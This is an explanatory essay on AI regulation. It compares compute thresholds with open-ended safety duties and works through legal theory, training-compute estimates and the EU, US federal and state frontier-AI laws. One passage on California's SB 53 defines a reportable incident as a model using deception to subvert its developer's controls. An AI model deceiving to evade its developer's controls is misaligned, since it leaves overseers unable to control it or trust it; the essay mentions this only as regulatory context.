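# Compute thresholds and open-ended safety duties in AI regulation

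## Rules, open-ended duties and training compute

Compute thresholds and open-ended safety duties are two ways to regulate advanced artificial intelligence. Under a compute threshold, a law covers models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. An open-ended safety duty requires a developer to meet a goal or a level of care, such as reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and a regulator or court judges whether the developer has done so.

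The first compute threshold came in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order on entering office, as the law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold at 10^25 operations and also imposes open-ended duties on the companies above it. A legislature can therefore use both thresholds and open-ended duties, and most of the argument is over how much to rely on each and in which part of a law.

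### A speed limit and a safe speed

A *rule* is a legal norm that fixes its conditions in advance, so that applying it takes little judgement. To enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h, for example, a police officer needs only a reading from a radar gun. An *open-ended duty* states a goal or a level of care and leaves the content to judgement in each case. To enforce a duty to "drive at a safe speed", the officer needs to know about the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres, and must also decide how much risk is too much.

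Legal theorists call open-ended norms "standards". The term "open-ended duty" avoids confusion with technical specifications, such as ISO's, which are also called standards in AI policy. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, described a standard as referring directly to an objective of the law, and gave good faith, due care and reasonableness as examples. A judge applying a standard has to find the facts and then weigh them against that objective. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and courts giving a standard its content afterwards.

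The two roads differ in *determinacy*, the degree to which a norm's text and the facts settle, before anyone acts, whether and how the norm applies. A driver doing 110 on the first road can tell from the dashboard whether that is legal, while a driver doing 80 in light rain on the second can only estimate what a court would think. Many norms fall in between, such as "keep a two-second gap". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar spectrum for AI regulation, from the principle that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure to a requirement to fine-tune models with one named technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. On its account, regulators choose a point on this spectrum and can choose a different one for each requirement.

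A speed limit of 100 km/h is meant to prevent crashes. Speed is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the lawmaker wants to control. The limit is *over-inclusive* because it prohibits some harmless driving. A careful driver doing 110 on a dry, empty motorway at dawn breaks it but endangers almost no one. It is also *under-inclusive* because it permits some dangerous driving, such as doing 95 in thick fog, which may well kill someone. A single number can easily have both faults. Kennedy's example is the age of majority. If the law denies young people legal capacity because immature people lack free will, setting the age at 21 excludes many immature people but not all, and it also excludes some who are perfectly mature.

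Changing the speed limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of 120 would penalize fewer careful drivers but miss more reckless ones. The open-ended duty avoids both errors in principle because it targets danger directly, but it leaves the driver subject to the judgment of whoever decides what was safe. Kennedy thought the choice depended on which kind of arbitrariness does more harm. A legislature that adopts the age limit has decided that a crude number does less harm than having officials apply "free will" to each person directly.

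The same terms apply to AI, with training compute in place of speed and the risk of serious harm in place of crashes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds but call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They write that a low threshold may cover harmless models, while a high one may miss dangerous models.

### Hart, Kennedy and Schauer

Rules, like duties, can be indeterminate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why, which he called "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart starts from the fact that law mostly has to address classes of people, acts and things, since it cannot give separate directions to each individual. The words for these classes have unclear boundaries. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car falls in the rule's "core",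 where nobody needs to argue about whether the rule applies. A bicycle or a pair of roller skates falls in its "penumbra", where the wording does not settle the question and the official has to decide what the law ought to be. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart wanted to answer the legal realists, who in Hart's view treated hard appeal cases as typical of law and so exaggerated how uncertain it is.

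Lon Fuller replied with a counterexample from within the core. Some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what the rule is for. The same objection can be raised against a compute threshold, since some models may cross it and be unable to do anything the legislature feared.

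Frederick Schauer's own theory gives a reason to resist Fuller, at least some of the time. In a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew describes its central idea, entrenchment. A rule rests on a generalisation, such as that driving above a certain speed is dangerous. The generalisation is entrenched when it continues to control decisions even in cases where experience contradicts it. Over- and under-inclusion are then not defects in Schauer's sense, although they do raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. If officers waived a speed limit of 100 whenever a driver's speed had in fact been safe, the limit would become a duty to drive safely, with 100 only as a guide.

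Entrenchment also varies in strength, and the EU Act's compute threshold is less entrenched than a speed limit. The Act only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm. The provider can argue against that classification to the European Commission, which can also designate models by its own decision.

Kennedy also distinguished general norms from particular ones, and treated this distinction as logically separate from the one between rules and standards. A duty of reasonable care with firearms is more particular than a duty of reasonable care with anything dangerous, but both are open-ended. Rules vary in the same way, and the wider a rule's scope, the worse it fits its purpose. The revoked US order set a general threshold of 10^26 for AI models. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly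 on biological sequence data, based on a more specific guess about where the danger lay.

Kennedy also made the political argument that people who favour rigid rules in private law tend towards individualism, while those who favour standards tend towards altruism. Readers can use his definitions without accepting that argument.

### Trigger and content

Every law of this kind has a *trigger*, which is the test that decides who is covered, and *content*, which is what those people must do. Each can be a rule or open-ended, so there are four combinations.

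Road laws can also combine a determinate part with an open one. "Lorries over ten tonnes may not exceed 80 km/h" is determinate in both its trigger (when the law applies) and its content (what it requires). "Lorries over ten tonnes must travel at a safe speed" keeps the determinate trigger but leaves the content open. "Unusually hazardous vehicles may not exceed 80 km/h" has an open trigger and determinate content, so drivers know what the law requires but may not know whether it applies to them. "Unusually hazardous vehicles must travel at a safe speed" is open in both parts.

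| | Content is a rule | Content is open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger is a rule** | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked): above 10^26 operations, notify the government | EU AI Act: above 10^25 operations, assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| **Trigger is open-ended** | A specimen clause from Schuett and colleagues: test any "frontier" system for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol | An example from Kennedy: use reasonable care with "any dangerous instrumentality" |

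The specimen clause's trigger counts as open-ended because Schuett and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities of the day, and someone has to judge which systems qualify. In the last cell, "reasonable care" means the care a prudent person would take given the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of preventing it.

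Statutes usually combine rules with open-ended duties. In the EU AI Act, the same training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations triggers both a duty to notify the Commission, which is close to a pure rule, and an open-ended duty to mitigate risk.

The table also shows that thresholds and duties are not alternatives when a threshold determines which companies are covered and a duty determines what they must do. A person can think that 10^25 is a good way to decide which companies a regulator should look at, but a very poor way to decide what those companies should do. Heim and Koessler take a position close to this. They want compute to serve as an initial filter and say that it should generally not determine, by itself, which safety measures a company must take. A person can also object to vague duties while accepting the compute threshold that decides who bears them.

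### What training compute is

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that analogy a chip's performance is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand to reach 10^26.

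In practice developers run thousands of chips at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost at 2024 prices in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* A training run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $10 million, and one at the American threshold of 10^26 roughly $104 million. These figures assume newer H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak, with 50% added to the cost for failed runs and bugs.

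Training compute is linked to risk through *scaling laws*, which are regularities in how a model's errors shrink as its training grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes and measured their "loss", a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, over more than six orders of magnitude. The curve was a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as loss ≈ L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is the level below which loss will not fall, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. It treats the law as a local description of experiments, not as a theorem. Two further steps connect loss to danger.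 First, models with lower loss tend to do more things well, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that particular abilities arrive less smoothly than loss falls. Second, Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that their failures matter more because more people rely on them. A legislature that accepts all of these steps can treat a large training run as a warning before the model exists.

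### Counting the operations

Developers rarely need to count operations one by one. For the most common kind of language model a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of 6 by counting the operations needed for each token. The computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

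In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts the formula as one way to estimate compute for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues say that this is safe when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers representing each token) exceeds a twelfth of the text length in tokens. The Commission's footnote seems to misstate this condition, comparing the text length with the number of parameters instead. Any modern language model meets the footnote's condition, even one trained on texts long enough for the omitted work to matter.

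Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, makes a clean worked case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states the same total. The model's training compute is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs one more step. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, whose parameters form many blocks, of which only a few work on any given token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters in all but uses only 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Idle parameters cost no arithmetic, so N should be the active number. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the same convention when it compares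 the compute behind open models. That gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion parameters as N by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is more than Llama's total and would put the model well over the European threshold.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which can be used to check such a figure without looking inside the model. This estimate multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. With the peak of 989 trillion operations a second and the 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in its own H100 example, the total is about 5.0 × 10^24 operations. That is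 about 1.5 times the formula's result, mostly because the 50% is a guess, whereas DeepSeek would know the true share. Both estimates put the model below 10^25.

Both calculations leave open which operations count. The Llama figure covers *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, but not the later stages that turn it into a usable assistant. Heim and Koessler would also count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later stages usually added only about 1% more compute when they wrote, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the capabilities of a model that may pose systemic risk. If a developer generates 100 artificial training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the samples are publicly accessible.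 Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek-V3 got some of its reasoning ability this way from one of the company's R1 models. Under the Commission's list, the compute used to train that R1 model doesn't count toward V3's total, although the compute used to produce unpublished samples for V3 would. This is another example of Hart's penumbra, because people can disagree about which compute counts toward the threshold even though the threshold itself is an exact number.

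The Commission allows for some of this uncertainty by accepting estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This margin does not affect where the two 2024 models fall. Llama's total could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which is between the two thresholds, and DeepSeek's stays well under both. But a developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and cannot tell from the estimate alone whether its model is above the European threshold.

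## How current laws combine thresholds and duties

The EU AI Act presumes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover the model because their thresholds all start at 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3 is below every threshold, but the European Commission could still decide to apply the Act's systemic-risk rules to it. The laws differ more in their duties than in their thresholds. Some only require developers to file reports, while others require them to limit the risk of catastrophe.

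### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, this test would be open-ended, and the threshold would move each time someone released a better model. Article 51 gives a definite answer in most cases by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

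The Act's first revision did not change the threshold. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists its main changes as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and some simplification. The consolidated text of that date, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

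A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. It may argue in the notification that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", which puts the burden on the provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before complying risks breaching them in the meantime.

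The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the training data, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Most have no numerical cutoff. The exception is market impact, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, according to the annex text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

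The European threshold therefore works as a rule in ordinary cases, with room for judgement about models above and below it. The duties it triggers are much less definite. Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, requires a provider to evaluate its model with tools "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". An engineer could not work out from these phrases how many tests to run or how much risk may remain when the model goes on sale.

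Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists the deadlines the code sets in place of "without undue delay". A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious breach of its cybersecurity, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report damage to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

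The code is less exact on testing. It requires outside evaluators unless the provider's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find suitable experts. Somebody has to judge what counts as similar and how hard the provider looked.

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market then, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

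### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110 had a precise trigger and a fairly precise duty. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model, and the results of its safety tests. The order did not require the company to make the model safe or to withhold it if the tests went badly. The order was revoked in January 2025, but its threshold remained in use, and CSIS describes 10^26 as the reference point for most of the state bills that followed. The federal government has not replaced the reporting duty. A June 2026 order set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release.

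California's SB 1047 would have attached a much heavier duty to the same threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and it set lower thresholds for fine-tuned versions of those models. If Clark's estimate is right that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, the compute and cost tests would probably have covered nearly the same models at first. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have excluded some models above 10^26.

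SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely. A developer can check whether its shutdown procedure works, but has no comparable way to check whether its care was reasonable or its remaining risk unreasonable. A court might have had to decide both questions without any earlier AI cases to rely on. The bill also placed duties on auditors and the operators of large computing clusters.

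Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the best-known passage of his veto message, he objected that the threshold was under-inclusive. The bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models", he wrote, and so might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected, in effect, that the threshold was over-inclusive, because the bill would have imposed strict requirements on even the basic functions of a large model, wherever people used it.

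Both complaints apply to any law that selects models by size alone. The EU's powers to designate small models and exempt large ones partly address them. California's next law did not include such powers.

### California's SB 53

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced by Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 and adds a revenue test. A company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above 10^26 is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the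 original training run.

Both tests have definite answers, and no official can designate a smaller developer. The legislature acknowledged Newsom's point about small models only in its findings, where it accepted that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The bigger change from SB 1047 was in the duty. Instead of reasonable care, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The legislature left the quality of these approaches to the developer. The California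 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The nearest phrase to "reasonable care" is "due care", which occurs only in the findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking it.

The statute takes the unusual approach of having developers write the detailed rules themselves and then holding them to those rules. Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to run a particular set of tests before every release is bound to run them, but if it promises only to "consider appropriate testing", it has committed to very little, and it is not clear that the Attorney General could object.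 The penalty therefore gives developers some reason to write vaguely. Publication encourages them to be more specific, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are exact, but deciding whether an event qualifies takes more judgement. Theft of a model's weights, or trained parameters, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Deception by a model counts if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property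 damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The two numbers are clear, but a developer would mostly have to judge what counts as "material".

Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, report critical incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, as do those in New York's law and the Illinois bill. A start-up with $50 million of revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have duties under SB 53 but would not face its fines. In Europe, it would have all the duties in Article 55.

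Legislators and lobbyists bargained over the threshold and the duty. The Assembly committee records that amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The European threshold of 10^25 appears to catch about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The real numbers are probably higher because many developers keep their training compute secret.

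### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also included an open-ended duty that could have stopped a release, since it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

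New York's original RAISE Act never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The triggers are now 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the new article omits the prohibition on unreasonably risky deployment. As in California's law, "due care" appears only in the findings. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

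New York's version is stricter than California's in several places. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that it has. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and each day without one can cost $1,000. Penalties for the main violations go up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, CSIS notes that lawmakers removed an earlier version's whistleblower protections.

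The amended act also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make regulations. The office could use this power to specify what some of the vaguer duties require, somewhat as the Code of Practice does for Article 55. But the only examples the act gives are extra reporting and publication requirements, and the power probably doesn't extend to deciding how safe a model has to be.

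Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the newest of the three, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the "same core regulatory template" as California and New York. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports (CSIS gives 15 days, which does not match the statute). Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and publish a framework from 1 January 2028.

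Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this a significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Several of the conditions are precise rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's main task is to apply a less precise standard, whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit can catch a company that did not run the tests it promised, but not necessarily one that followed a weak framework.

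Michigan's H.B. 4668 would set its thresholds in dollars rather than training compute. The bill, which was far from passing when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure was aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1. A dollar threshold is as definite as one measured in operations, but it covers a different set of models.

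The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and it has asked Congress for a light federal framework that would override them.

### Laws without a number

Ordinary negligence law applies alongside all three state laws. California and New York provide that their duties are "cumulative" with duties under other law, and the Illinois bill has the same clause. A developer that has published its framework and filed its reports can still owe damages to someone its model injures.

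Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable injury to others, and someone harmed by a lack of care can sue. It has no size threshold, so a small laboratory that fine-tunes a biology model on a few rented chips can be liable in the same way as a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations. This addresses Newsom's worry about small models. A court decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty and whether its care was adequate, so both the trigger and the content of the duty are open-ended. But the court usually decides after somebody has been hurt, so developers have to guess beforehand whether they have done enough.

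The United Kingdom's approach to AI is also open-ended in both parts, though it relies on regulators more than on courts. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government left the principles out of statute and asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications, to apply them in their own fields. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving a fixed definition. A bank's credit-scoring system can therefore come under the principles however little compute went into it. The principles' legal force comes from each regulator's existing powers. This works better for a hospital diagnostic tool, which has an obvious regulator, than for a general-purpose model,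 which may have several or none.

### The laws compared

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Which part is determinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Rebuttable presumption above 10^25; designation below it | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Mostly the trigger |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | Report to the federal government | Both |
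| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Reasonable care; ability to shut the model down | The trigger, and the shutdown duty |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days | The trigger and the deadlines |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour reports and a disclosure statement | The trigger and the deadlines |
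| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Same as SB 53 | As New York, with an annual independent audit | The trigger, the deadlines and the auditor's independence |
| Negligence | In force | Foreseeable risk of injury to others | Reasonable care | Neither |
| UK principles | Government policy since 2023 | AI, described by adaptivity and autonomy | Five principles, applied by existing regulators | Neither |

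All six measures aimed at frontier models have a number in the trigger. Five of them impose duties that are at least partly open-ended, while the sixth, the revoked executive order, required only reports. None of the six combines an open-ended trigger with exact requirements.

Most of these laws use both a threshold and a duty, so the dispute is mainly over how much weight to give each. The EU gives less weight to the threshold, since the Commission can exempt models above it or include models below it, and more to the duty to mitigate risk. In the three American states, the threshold is decisive, and the duty is mostly to disclose a safety plan and follow it. California's history suggests that the strictness of the duty can affect whether a bill becomes law more than the threshold does. Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it regulated models by size, but he later signed a bill that dropped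 the duty of reasonable care, kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test.

Politics aside, supporters of the lighter duty argue that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives this reason for calling mandated transparency the right starting point. Rapid change can also favour a duty of reasonable care, because a court can apply that duty to a new technique without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

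## The case for measurable triggers

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds even though they regard compute as only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Much of the case for a numerical threshold is that companies and officials can tell in advance whether a model exceeds it. The law can then work tolerably well even when the threshold is slightly too high or too low.

### The argument from determinacy

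The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can find out before it trains a model whether the law will apply.
2. An outsider, such as a regulator or a cloud-computing company, can check the answer.
3. Officials treat like cases alike, because they apply the same number to everyone.
4. Officials have less room to favour a company or to give in to pressure from one.
5. Small developers know that they are exempt without paying anyone to tell them.
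6. Therefore, a measurable number should decide which models and companies the law covers.

Heim and Koessler make the points about advance knowledge, outside checks and small developers. The points about equal treatment and official discretion are much older than AI. Kennedy, for instance, called certainty and the restraint of official arbitrariness the two great virtues of rules.

Equal treatment and restraint on officials are matters of fairness, and they would matter even if judging each case cost nothing. Outside checks and easy exemptions are mainly matters of cost, since a rich enough regulator could investigate every company and a rich enough start-up could hire a lawyer. Advance knowledge involves both, because it seems unfair to punish a company under a law it could not have known applied to it, and planning a training run without knowing is expensive. Showing that an open-ended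 trigger would be cheap to run therefore answers only part of the argument for measurable triggers.

Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve chips for them, so the European Commission tells providers in its guidelines to estimate their total compute before a run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training could push the model over the threshold.

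An earlier version of California's SB 1047 had a trigger that gave developers much less warning. According to the blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and also models that their developers expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. To apply the capability test, a developer would have had to predict the abilities of a model it had not yet trained and compare them with those of a hypothetical 2024 model. Legislators replaced this with the final bill's thresholds for compute and cost. According to the post, the change severely weakened the bill, which no longer covered smaller models that were just as capable.

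A compute threshold guarantees equal treatment only for models trained with equal compute, which weakens the premise that it treats like cases alike. If one of two such models is far more dangerous, the threshold still treats them the same. An official applying an open-ended test could tell them apart, although two officials might disagree about a single model. The threshold provides consistency, which is only part of fairness.

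A numerical threshold also shifts most of the political pressure to the legislature, as the bargaining over California's revenue threshold showed. Pressure at that stage affects a whole class of companies and leaves a public record, whereas an official who decides that one company's model isn't "frontier" may leave little record. The EU accepts some of this risk by letting the Commission exempt and designate individual models.

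The effect of a compute threshold on small developers depends heavily on where it is set. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, so a start-up with $1 million to spend on computing could quickly tell that it was not covered. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25. He said it could impose costs on smaller developers, which might give better-funded laboratories an advantage. The problem grows with time, because cheaper chips let smaller companies pass any fixed threshold. The revenue tests in the American state laws protect small companies more directly and are just as clear-cut.

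### Kaplow's cost model

Kaplow's 1992 economic model makes the cost premises more precise. A legal norm costs money when lawmakers settle its content, when people work out what it requires of them, and when a court or regulator applies it to their conduct. Rules usually cost more to create than open-ended duties but less to interpret and apply. Lawmakers do the research for a rule once, whereas under an open-ended duty each company does some of that research itself, and a court may repeat it later.

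Let W be the cost of writing a norm, a the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times that people apply it. The total cost is then:

Rule: W(rule) + n × a(rule)

Open-ended duty: W(duty) + n × a(duty)

The rule is cheaper overall when n is greater than the extra cost of writing it divided by the saving each time:

n > (W(rule) − W(duty)) ÷ (a(duty) − a(rule))

Suppose a rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $0.4 million per application. It breaks even at 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 applications.

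| Applications | Saving from the rule | Saving minus the extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2 million | −$8 million |
| 25 | $10 million | 0 |
| 200 | $80 million | +$70 million |

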